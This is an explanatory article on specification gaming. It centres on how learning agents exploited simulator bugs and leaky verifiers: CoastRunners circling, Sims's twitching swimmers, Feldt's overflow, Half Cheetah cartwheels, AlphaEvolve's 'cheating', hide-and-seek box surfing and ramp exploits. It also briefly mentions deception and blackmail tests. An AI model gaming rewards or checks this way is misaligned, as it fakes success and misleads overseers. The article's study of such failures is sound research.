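# Simulator and physics-engine glitches among the famous cases of specification gaming

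## Specification gaming and the published collections of cases

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the outcome its designer intended. This wording follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2020), which compares the behaviour to that of a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. Many researchers call the same thing "reward hacking". Most of the famous cases come from programs that learn or evolve by trial and error, usually inside a simulated world or a video game.

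People who work on AI safety cite these cases to show how hard it is to tell a machine what one wants. Some of the cases clearly do show this. In others, the designer asked for something sensible but the simulator had a bug, and it is less obvious what those cases show.

### How an optimiser works

An optimiser searches for behaviour with a high score. It tries many candidate behaviours, scores each one, keeps or strengthens those that scored well, and repeats this, often millions of times. The designer supplies the environment and the objective. The environment is everything the behaviour acts on, including the rules that decide what follows from each action. The objective is the quantity that the search maximises. The environment is very often a simulator, a program that computes what happens next. A simulator of moving bodies is called a physics engine. Simulators are popular because they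 are cheap and can run much faster than real time.

Evolutionary search is modelled on animal breeding. The program starts with a population of candidates, such as a few hundred random controllers for a legged robot, and runs each one in the simulator. A fitness function, the field's name for the objective, scores each candidate. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) suggest the distance the robot walks before it falls as an intuitive fitness function. To produce the next generation, the program copies the controllers that travelled farthest, makes small random changes to the copies, and tests those in turn. A gait emerges without anyone writing it, because better walkers leave more descendants.

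Reinforcement learning usually improves a single learner, the agent, instead of breeding a population. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy, which in modern systems is computed by a neural network, determines which action the agent takes in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The goal is a high total reward over the long run, so a policy can give up a little reward now for more later. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, use the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. They also show how easily such a scheme goes wrong. If a designer wants a clean house with everything in its place but rewards the robot for having little visible clutter, the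 robot could do well by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

With either method, the designer's wishes affect the search only through the objective and the rules of the environment, so anything the designer took for granted and left out of both has no effect on the result. Even a small omission can matter, as in an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of lifting the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is fairly difficult, the agent flipped the red block over, which also raised its bottom face.

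### The boat race

Probably the best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a video game about racing boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that the company trained on the game. Most players understand that the goal is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal well enough, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

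The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score averaged 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

Why does circling pay? Krakovna and colleagues put it down to badly designed reward shaping. Shaping means giving some reward on the way to a goal, because a reward that comes only at the finish line is hard to learn from. (In this case the intermediate reward was the game's own scoring system.) Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", a condition that is easy to state. The designer assigns every state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, which one can think of as how promising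 that state is, and the shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number at or slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity. Over a whole trip the intermediate terms cancel, and only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start remains. A boat that goes round in a circle and comes back to the same state has therefore earned exactly nothing from shaping, however many laps it does. The targets in CoastRunners don't work like this. Each one adds points and nothing ever takes them away, so every lap of the lagoon is profit.

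Dharna and colleagues add the qualification that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon, so one cannot judge a reward function without looking at the environment around it. That seems right, and it explains how a sensible team could miss the problem. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the game malfunctioned. The targets reappeared because that is how the game works, and someone who knew the rules thoroughly could have worked out in advance that circling would beat racing. This is objective misspecification in the strict sense, where the objective rewards unwanted behaviour even when the environment works as its designers believe it does.

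The boat can be compared with the virtual creatures that the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved in 1994. Some of them twitched small body parts so quickly that errors built up in the simulator's arithmetic and propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Wanting the creatures to swim fast was reasonable, but the simulated water failed. This is usually called a glitch, which is behaviour of a simulator, game or other program that its designers did not intend and would call a fault.

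Both cases appear on the standard lists of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues can include both because they use "task specification" broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward, though whether a glitch should count as a flaw in the objective is open to dispute. The answer affects what one learns from the cases, because better simulation can fix the kind of problem Sims had, but even a flawless copy of the game would not have helped OpenAI, which had rewarded the wrong thing.

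### Where the cases come from

For a long time, researchers mostly shared these stories in person, at conferences and in research groups. Lehman and colleagues explain why few were published. An exploit usually ruins the experiment, so the researcher fixes the bug and reruns it, and the published paper describes the second run. Surprise is also subjective, which makes it hard to fit into a scientific article.

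Their own collection was an attempt to record the stories before people forgot or garbled them. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for digital evolution, the field that runs evolutionary processes on computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, which represents the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the accounts are first-hand.

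The organisers then sorted the anecdotes into four groups. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where the experimenter's measure failed to capture what the experimenter wanted. "Unintended debugging" covers cases where evolution exploited a software or hardware bug that nobody had noticed. The other two groups cover results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations and results that resemble solutions found in nature. Anecdotes in these two groups need not involve gaming, so 32 is not a count of specification gaming cases.

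Creatures bred by Sims appear in both of the first two groups. The twitching swimmers are listed under unintended debugging, and the creatures he bred to move over land are under misspecified fitness functions. The land creatures' fitness was their average ground velocity during ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid, and covered ground quickly by falling over. Gravity worked properly in that simulation. Sims fixed the problem by changing the test to let each creature settle before its motion began to count.

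Krakovna (2018) published a second, open-ended collection in *Specification gaming examples in AI* on 2 April of that year. It merged several existing lists, including those of the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. The collection is a public spreadsheet, and anyone can propose a case through a form. Each entry has a short description, the original source and a credit to whoever passed the case on. The list had 30 entries at the start and about 60 by April 2020.

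Krakovna edits the summaries and decides which cases belong on the list. The criterion for inclusion is narrower than the one Lehman and colleagues used, because a case must be a clear hack of the stated objective and not just a surprising or second-rate solution. When the list had 50 entries, Krakovna estimated that it had taken only about ten hours in total, because other people had done the hard work of finding and summarising the cases.

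Krakovna has used the list for outreach and for research. In outreach, she uses the number of cases to argue that the problem needs a general solution. People shown a single case usually reply that the designer should just close that loophole. That reply is less convincing after 50 cases, because each loophole looks obvious only in hindsight and nobody would have thought of all 50 beforehand. The argument is a good one, but because it depends on the number of cases, it matters what kind of cases they are. Fifty bad objectives would suggest that people are poor at writing objectives, but if a large share of the cases are simulator bugs, the list is partly evidence about the quality of simulators.

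Krakovna, who compiled the best-known list, found its examples useful in research for distinguishing two kinds of failure. In "reward gaming", the designer has written the reward function incorrectly. In "reward tampering", the fault lies in how the reward function is implemented or embedded in the environment. Krakovna classed the boat race as reward gaming, and classed as reward tampering the case of an agent that triggered a bug in the arcade game Q\*bert and collected a huge number of points.

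The newest collection appeared in August 2026. Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman and Krakovna, present it as a sequel to the 2018 paper that covers all of machine learning, including language models. They asked for stories through their networks and on social media, and wrote directly to researchers who they thought might have one, sometimes because they had already heard it from them over drinks at a conference. The collection has 26 anecdotes representing more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. With one exception, the collection leaves out tests in which researchers build a scenario to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, because the compilers wanted behaviour that people came across while trying to do something else.

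The total again includes cases that are not specification gaming. The paper opens with successes such as Move 37, the 2016 move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished professional players. Twelve of the anecdotes are in the chapter on reward hacking, six under flawed rewards and six under weaknesses in the environment, though the paper warns that the boundary between the two is "fuzzy". Some anecdotes in the chapters on language models and science also involve exploits.

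One of the paper's stated aims was to check the historical accuracy of the stories, and firsthand accounts from the people involved are more reliable than hearsay. The paper still contains some minor errors. For example, it places CoastRunners among the Atari games of a standard research suite, whereas OpenAI's post describes experiments with Universe, the company's own software for training agents.

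These three collections overlap, so their agreement is considerably weaker evidence than agreement among three independent surveys. An archived copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, 14 of which came from the 2018 paper by Lehman and colleagues. The boat race and several other cases appear in both the spreadsheet and the 2026 paper.

The compilers also looked for surprising cases, which is a poor way to find typical ones. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploits of bugs are often entertaining and surprise people "almost by definition", since the researcher usually didn't know the bug was there. An agent that scores a little too well on a slightly wrong objective makes a duller story, and its designers may never notice. So the collections could easily contain a larger share of glitches than everyday practice does. It is impossible to tell from the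 collections how much larger, because the compilers didn't count the experiments in which nothing odd happened.

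## Arithmetic errors in physics simulators

A physics engine computes motion as a series of snapshots a short time apart and approximates what happens in between. The approximation is usually good enough for the motions the programmer had in mind. But an optimiser tries many others and keeps whatever scores highest, so an error that is negligible in ordinary use can dominate the result. Sims's twitching swimmers, among the oldest cases in the collections, exploited such an error.

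### Errors from the time step

Suppose the program stores a position and a velocity for every body. It adds up the forces on each body, such as gravity, muscles and water resistance, and divides by the body's mass to get its acceleration. Then it advances the clock by a small time step $h$. The new velocity is the old velocity plus the acceleration times $h$, and the new position is the old position plus the old velocity times $h$. The program then recomputes the forces at the new positions, and so on. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, ten simulated seconds take 1,000 of these cycles.

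The error arises because real forces change continuously as bodies move, but the program holds each acceleration and velocity fixed for a whole step. (A long step can also carry a body into the floor before the program checks for contact, which is how some simulated soft robots got a push that real physics would not give them.) The recipe above, which uses only values from the start of each step, is called the explicit Euler method. It is the simplest method, and it adds energy to anything that oscillates.

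A weight on a frictionless spring shows why. Let $x$ be the weight's distance from its resting point, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its angular frequency, which measures how fast it oscillates: one full oscillation takes $2\pi/\omega$ seconds. The spring gives the weight an acceleration of $-\omega^2 x$, so one Euler step is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n.$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. Substituting the new position and velocity gives

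$$E_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v_n - h\omega^2 x_n)^2 + \omega^2 (x_n + h v_n)^2\right] = \left(1 + (\omega h)^2\right) E_n,$$

because the two terms containing $x_n v_n$ cancel. A real frictionless spring would keep its energy constant. The simulated one multiplies its energy by $1 + (\omega h)^2$ at every step, wherever the weight happens to be.

In a 1,000-step simulation with $h = 0.01$ and $\omega = 1$, each step multiplies the energy by 1.0001. The energy grows by about 10 percent in total, which someone watching the screen would hardly notice. At $\omega = 10$, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01, and the total grows about 21,000-fold. The top speed is proportional to the square root of the energy, so it grows about 145-fold.

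Over a fixed time $T$, the growth is roughly $e^{\omega^2 h T}$, so making the motion ten times faster multiplies the exponent by a hundred, while halving the time step only halves it. In the fast example, halving the step still leaves about 150-fold growth and doubles the simulation's running time.

If water resistance slows the weight in proportion to its velocity, with strength $c$, the factor per step becomes, on average, $1 - ch + (\omega h)^2$, so energy builds up only if $\omega^2 h$ is greater than $c$. With $c = 0.5$ and the same time step, the threshold is an angular frequency of about 7, or slightly more than one oscillation per second. The simulator seems to work for slower movements, which die away as they should, but faster ones gain more energy from the error than they lose to the water.

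Sims's swimmers fit this pattern. Sims simulated water by switching off gravity and adding resistance to moving surfaces, and he selected creatures for how far they travelled in a given time. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but let errors accumulate when creatures moved faster. Some creatures gained free energy from these errors by twitching. They didn't need to represent the bug for this behaviour to evolve, because a mutant that twitched slightly faster than its parent also travelled slightly further.

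In the published version of Sims's experiment, the score gave extra weight to speed in the last part of the trial, so that a creature couldn't win with one good push at the start. If that rule was in place when the twitching appeared, it would have made the exploit score higher, since accumulated errors are largest at the end. The spring is only an illustration, and is much simpler than Sims's code, which simulated jointed creatures with muscles.

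The creatures' speed made the fault easy to see. The web page for Sims's video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) mentions "bloopers" that show unexpected methods of cheating. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims patched the exploits and that the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed physics. The published swimmers were still selected for speed, but the published simulator used a more accurate method, which computes the forces several times within each step, estimates the error and shortens the step when the error is too large. This was presumably the patch for the twitching.

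For the spring alone, an even smaller repair is enough. Swapping two lines of code makes the program update the velocity first and then use the new velocity to update the position. The quantity $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\omega^2 x v$ then stays exactly constant, which keeps the energy within fixed bounds however long the simulation runs, as long as $\omega h$ is below 2. The programmer can make this change without having to work out what they really want.

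### Numbers too large to store

A computer usually stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, which limits how large the number can be. Exceeding that limit is called an overflow. The result depends on the type of number, and with some types it is a small number that looks normal.

The software engineer Robert Feldt ran into an overflow in 1997 while evolving programs to brake landing aircraft. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a runway system, though Lehman and colleagues place it on an aircraft carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape. Every ten metres, the program sets the brake pressure on the drums, based on how much cable has been let out and how fast the drum is turning.

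Feldt's objective was careful by the standards of the field. It penalized a program for failing to stop the aircraft within 335 metres, putting more than 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable or tape, decelerating the pilot at more than 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity, or pulling harder than the aircraft's structure could bear. The system added up the penalties over 25 test landings, and a perfect program would score zero.

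Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately and braked even heavy bombers efficiently. Feldt looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and began to suspect the simulator. The fault was in how it calculated the force when the aircraft's hook attached to the cable. If the force was enormous, the number overflowed and sometimes became zero. A force of zero meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the program got a perfect score.

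An overflow can cause a simulator to record a very large force as zero. An unsigned 16-bit integer can hold values from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to 65,535 returns it to 0, like a car's odometer rolling over. If a simulator stored force in newtons this way, it would record 655,360 newtons, which is exactly ten times 65,536, as zero, and 655,400 newtons as 40. A force of 655,360 newtons is nearly twice what Feldt's cable was allowed to carry, and it would decelerate the lightest aircraft in the tests, at 4,000 kilograms, at almost 17 times the acceleration of gravity. An optimiser that minimises the recorded force would therefore favour braking hard enough to cause such an overflow.

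Lehman and colleagues call the error a floating-point overflow, but the actual mechanism must have been somewhat different, because floating-point numbers, the usual type for physical quantities, normally overflow to a special value for infinity instead of rolling over. Perhaps the simulator converted the force to an integer at some point, or perhaps the story became simpler in the retelling. An aircraft subject to no force would never stop, and the published objective penalises that heavily. So the overflow probably corrupted the force measurement used in the score, while the simulated aircraft went on braking.

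Lehman and colleagues don't describe the repair, but the results Feldt published in 1998 show no sign of the exploit. Feldt tested 80 evolved programs on 10,000 landings each. They failed about 1,300 on average, and the best program failed 392. The problem was evidently hard for these programs, so they probably evolved after the fix.

The purpose of the 1998 experiment made errors in the simulator especially dangerous. Feldt wanted many different programs for the same job, in the hope that they would fail on different landings and that voting among them could correct individual mistakes. But he evaluated all of them with the same simulator, so an error there could affect every program. Feldt called the simulator a single point of failure and wrote that it was crucial for the evaluation environment to be free from errors.

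In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), Feldt also used a larger set of 400 evolved programs to test the requirements themselves. None of the programs exceeded the cable's limit, so Feldt suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. The suggestion at least passes a rough check. Stopping the most energetic aircraft, at 88.1 million joules, within 335 metres takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons, well under the limit of 360. The check matters because, after the overflow, the simulator might still have been underestimating the force.

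An overflow is less useful to an optimiser when the simulator detects it. In Half Cheetah, a standard task in the physics engine MuJoCo, the reward is essentially how fast a simplified, two-legged cheetah runs to the right. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) used this task to test whether automatic search could choose a learning algorithm's settings better than a human expert. The algorithm learned a model of how the cheetah's body moves and used it to plan ahead. One of the search methods periodically replaced the worst learners with copies of the best ones, with slightly altered settings.

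The automatic search's scores were up to about ten times as high as the expert's. Some of the tuned agents did repeated cartwheels instead of running, which let them build up far more speed. The top five scored around 50,000 over 1,000 steps. In the standard version of the task, where speed is in metres per second, that is an average of about 50 metres per second, considerably faster than a real cheetah. Some agents went so fast that the simulation failed with an overflow error.

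MuJoCo logged a warning that identified the problem. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the experiment, includes a sample warning of an unstable simulation, with an invalid or "huge value" among the accelerations about 40 simulated seconds into a run. Whether a team saw this failure could depend on how it tuned its agents. One search method went back to an earlier saved version whenever performance dropped sharply. An agent has to stumble before it can learn to cartwheel, and this method discarded agents that stumbled, so its agents reliably learned a fast running gait instead.

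The agent in Half Cheetah got its reward from cartwheels, because the objective rewarded speed without requiring the agent to run. The overflow brought no reward and ended the episode, though people often cite the case as an agent exploiting an overflow. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* correctly describes an algorithm that exploited the reward for forward velocity, with the overflow as the result. In this respect the cheetah is closer to the boat race than to Feldt's aircraft. A penalty for rolling over would have stopped the cartwheels without any change to MuJoCo. Still, Zhang and colleagues describe a bug that lets the forward speed go up to infinity, which no real body could do, so the simulator is also partly at fault.

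Zhang and colleagues ended their published learning curves at the point where the error had halted a third of the agents. Lambert and colleagues called for a new generation of simulators and tasks. They also had a broader worry that the field's own measure of progress was open to gaming, because researchers had spent years competing for the best scores in MuJoCo as a substitute for performance in the real world.

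### Checks at a finite number of points

Numerical loopholes also occur where there is no simulated body. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical constructions by evolving computer programs, using a language model instead of random mutation to change them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

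They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was a leaky verifier, a checking program that accepts things it should reject. This happened when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the verifier tested only a discrete version of it.

Suppose a verifier checks that a function is non-negative between 0 and 1 by testing it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. (This example doesn't come from the paper.) The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ passes because it equals 1 at all eleven points, but it falls to −1 halfway between each neighbouring pair and is negative over half of the interval. The Euler method has much the same weakness, because it also computes something only at isolated points, and the programmer trusts that nothing important happens in between.

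Testing more points would catch this particular function, but a faster oscillation could still pass, just as a faster twitch can make up for a shorter time step. A proper fix has to limit the function's values between the points. If neighbouring points are a distance $d$ apart, the function is at least $m$ at each of them, and its slope is never steeper than $L$, then the function can't fall below $m - Ld/2$ anywhere between them. For the cosine, $L$ is about 63, which gives a lower limit of about −2.1. A verifier using this rule would not certify the function, even though it passed all eleven tests.

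One reason not to use strict checks from the start is that they can make the search harder. In one of the problems, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Georgiev and colleagues could have scored each arrangement by the number of cylinders that touch, but a score based on the distances between them led to faster and more successful optimisation. With a count, an arrangement that almost works may score no better than one that is far from working. A smooth score lets the search improve gradually, but a nearly correct answer can then get a nearly perfect score, so somebody still has to check whether the final answer is exactly right.

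Researchers can tighten tolerances or penalise solutions that depend on them. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, explains its method with a geometrical example in which the score is a radius, optionally minus a small penalty for numerical instability. The paper leaves the mathematician to design checks whose scores reflect the intended mathematics. A stricter option is to use approximate scores only for the search and then require a proof. Georgiev and colleagues did this for one construction in a problem about finite sets that contain a line in every direction. One AI system proved that the construction worked, and another formalised the proof in Lean, a proof checker that requires every step to follow exactly and so has no numerical tolerance to exploit.

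## Collision and contact errors

A floor pushes on a foot only while the two are touching, so a physics engine has to detect when contact starts. Because the engine calculates positions only at intervals, a foot can be just above the floor in one snapshot and well inside it in the next. The engine has then missed the moment of contact and has to correct the overlap afterwards. Several of the best-known simulator exploits get their energy from that correction.

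### How an engine pushes bodies apart

At each step the engine moves every body and then checks which bodies overlap. Checking a body against a flat floor only requires comparing heights. For two moving bodies, the engine usually starts with a quick test of whether imaginary boxes drawn around them overlap. It compares the actual shapes only if the boxes overlap, since otherwise the bodies can't be touching.

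An engine that finds an overlap can change the bodies' velocities at once, as if they had just bounced off each other, or it can place an imaginary spring between them that pushes harder the deeper they overlap. (Some engines do both.) The spring is easier to analyse. If the overlap has depth $d$ and the spring has stiffness $k$, the force and the stored energy are

$$F = kd, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}kd^2.$$

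When a real body lands on a springy floor, it slows down as it sinks in, and the floor gives back no more energy than the body put in. In a simulator, the body can sink in before the engine adds the spring. Suppose a 1-kilogram body moving down at 2 metres per second is just touching the floor when the engine takes a snapshot. At the next snapshot, it is 2 millimetres deep if the time step is 1 millisecond, or 40 millimetres deep if the step is 20 milliseconds. In both cases, nothing has slowed it down, so it still has its full 2 joules of kinetic energy, and the spring's energy is added to that.

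A 20-millisecond step makes the overlap 20 times as deep as a 1-millisecond step does, so the spring stores 400 times as much energy. If the stiffness is 7,500 newtons per metre, the short step adds 0.015 joules and the long one adds 6. A real floor that stiff would have stopped the body at a depth of 23 millimetres. With the long step, the simulated spring pushes back with 300 newtons for the full 20 milliseconds, which changes the velocity by 6 metres per second. The body lands at 2 metres per second and leaves at 4, with four times the energy. With the short step, it would leave at almost exactly 2.

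This calculation ignores gravity and assumes that the engine updates the velocity before the position. That order keeps an ordinary spring stable, but it doesn't prevent the energy gain here, because the floor's spring switches on late and the extra energy is added at that moment.

The energy gain also depends on timing. If the same body had started the long step a little higher and reached a depth of only 20 millimetres, it would have left at 1 metre per second, slower than it arrived. Impacts can therefore gain or lose energy, and an optimiser keeps the bodies whose timing produces a gain.

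### Soft robots that shook themselves across the floor

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues tested whether evolution would produce more natural-looking bodies if it could use soft materials. Their robots were made of small cubes on a grid, usually with ten places along each side. Each place was empty or held one of four materials: soft support, stiff support, or one of two kinds of muscle, which swelled and shrank by 20 percent in opposite rhythm. The robots had no brain and their muscles pulsed at a fixed rate, so their movement depended on how the materials were arranged. A small network chose what went in each place, and evolution altered that network.

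The score was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. Each experiment had 35 runs of 1,000 generations, with 30 robots per generation. The simulator had to be fast because this came to about a million simulated robots.

Hiller and Lipson (2012) describe the simulator, VoxCAD, in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*. It models the floor as a spring of the kind described above. A stiffer spring needs a shorter time step, so they couldn't make the floor very hard and instead gave it the same stiffness as whichever cube was touching it. They knew this allowed "significant floor penetration" in some cases but accepted it because the overall behaviour looked right.

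Lehman and colleagues, including Cheney, describe an exploit that the 2013 paper doesn't mention. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how short its time steps had to be. It treated robots with many cubes as less stable and gave them shorter steps, so robots with few cubes got long ones. The robots evolved to have only a few cubes. Their lowest cubes sank into the floor between the long steps, and the corrective force then threw them upwards. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

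The researchers made three changes:

- They increased the damping on contact with the ground, which takes energy out of each bounce.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot.
- They adjusted the calculation of the time step so that cubes sank less far into the floor.

The repairs mattered for the published results because one experiment deliberately penalised robots for the number of cubes they used. A robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 places kept only 60 percent of its score. If the exploit had still worked, robots in that experiment would have benefited from shrinking in two ways, through the exploit and through a smaller penalty.

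Unusually, a robot's body in this case determined how accurately the simulator tested it. With a fixed time step, the robots might still have exploited the floor, but shrinking would not have helped them do so.

The published formula for VoxCAD doesn't quite match the story. Hiller and Lipson base the time step on the fastest natural vibration of any connection between two cubes, $\sqrt{k_b/m}$, where $k_b$ is the stiffness of the connection and $m$ is the mass of the lighter cube. The formula doesn't include the number of cubes, so a robot would get longer steps by giving up stiff material rather than by shrinking. Perhaps Cheney's team used a modified version, or perhaps a detail changed as the story was retold. In both the story and the formula, the evolving body sets the time step, which is enough to make the exploit possible.

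### Creatures that pushed on themselves

Collisions between parts of the same body can also cause simulator errors. When Sims selected creatures for jumping, some evolved to hit themselves. According to Lehman and colleagues, if a creature brought the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air.

Real animals can't jump by clapping, because colliding parts of one body push on each other equally hard in opposite directions, and the forces cancel for the body as a whole. Sims's program must have applied forces that didn't cancel. In the published version, the simulator went back and shortened its last step whenever a new overlap was deeper than a set tolerance. It also discarded creatures whose parts were stuck inside each other from the start, since they would have begun with a store of free energy.

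Many later researchers used a ready-made engine instead of writing their own, which saves work but doesn't eliminate the problem. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes one such attempt to rebuild Sims's experiment, warns of deficiencies and pitfalls in ready-made engines, even though it came from MathEngine, a company that made one.

In 2019 the YouTuber Code Bullet used Box2D, a popular engine for two-dimensional games, to teach a simulated figure to walk. The figure clipped one leg into the other and slid along the ground with what *Specification Gaming Examples* calls "phantom forces". Krakovna and colleagues describe the same figure as hooking its legs together. Neither account explains the mechanism, but the engine probably kept pushing the overlapping legs apart while the joints held them together. Legs locked this way could get a push at every simulation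 step, whereas a foot that sinks into the floor gets only one before it bounces away.

Another entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a creature that Jesús Higueras evolved in 2015 to stick to a ceiling for as long as possible. It was scored on its average height during the run, which is a sensible measure if the ceiling is solid. But the creature evolved to exploit a bug in the physics engine that let it snap out of the arena. Higueras could have fixed the engine, or removed the incentive to escape by giving no credit for height above the ceiling.

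Lehman and colleagues also report a case from NERO, a video game in which robots evolve while the player trains them. The game encouraged players to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls, because of a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine NERO used. Lehman and colleagues don't explain the bug. One guess is that each touch of the wall gave the robot a small upward push. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went back to walking around walls.

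### Hide-and-seek

The most famous exploits of this kind come from OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, although only some involve contact. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an arena simulated in MuJoCo, with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects, and lock objects so the other team couldn't shift them.

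Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40 percent, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned any reward. After that, the hiders got +1 at every step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The agents got no reward for using boxes or ramps, because the researchers wanted to see whether they would learn to use tools through competition alone.

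"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" describes six stages of strategy in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The agents began by running and chasing. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers had learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end at this stage.

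After 380 million games, the seekers began "box surfing". A seeker dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' fort. Quanta Magazine reported that the team had predicted the hiding, the chasing and the forts, but not the box surfing. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their fort. Their average reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock all the boxes.

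Baker and colleagues' explanation of box surfing suggests that the fault was in the movement rule the researchers had chosen, though Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, and it could do so whether or not it was standing on the ground. If it was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because pushing themselves forward would push the crate backward. The simulator, MuJoCo, seems to have correctly calculated the motion from a force that no real body could produce.

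The researchers also left box surfing in. "Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" lists it as the fifth of six stages and the defence against it as the sixth, so a third of the progression depends on an unrealistic rule. This weakens the claim that the strategies are relevant to humans, at least for those two stages, but not the claim that competition keeps producing new strategies.

The other three exploits aren't among the six stages, and Baker and colleagues don't say when in training they appeared. One was endless running. Dharna and colleagues write that the arena had no boundary in early versions, and that the hiders learned to pick up a movable wall and run away from the seekers forever, holding it up as a shield. The exploit didn't depend on a physics error. The designers responded by adding walls and a penalty of −10 for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre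 square.

The remaining two exploits involved ramps. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. *Specification Gaming Examples* reproduces OpenAI's statement that the hiders "abuse the contact physics". This clearly belongs with Cheney's soft robots, since the engine failed to keep two solid bodies apart. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, which launched them upwards. This also looks like the effect of a corrective force, although OpenAI describes only the behaviour, not the cause. Contact physics therefore certainly explains one of the four exploits and very probably a second, but not box surfing or endless running.

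In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking an object outside. That would discourage hiders from pushing a ramp through the wall, even if objects could still pass through it.

### A sensor that stayed on

Engines use contact to trigger events as well as to calculate forces, and this can also go wrong. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) tested a DeepMind agent, R2D3, on eight tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. One task, Wall Sensor Stack, starts in a small room with two blocks and a sensor on the wall. The agent gets its reward from a large apple in the next room, but the door stays open only while a block touches the sensor. The agent can't hold a block there and walk through the door at the same time, so it is meant to stack the blocks so that one rests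 against the sensor.

Three people provided a total of 100 demonstrations, stacking the blocks in every one. R2D3 learned from these and from its own attempts, but it ended up instead pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after the block was gone. Gulcehre and colleagues attributed this to a bug in the environment. The error is the opposite of the one in Cheney's simulator, which missed a contact that was there.

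R2D3 learned the exploit even though it was given demonstrations of people doing the task properly, which are an obvious way to convey an intention that the reward leaves out. The demonstrations mainly guided exploration. They brought the agent to the right part of the room with a block in its hands, and from there the reward determined what it learned.

### Finding exploits and patching them

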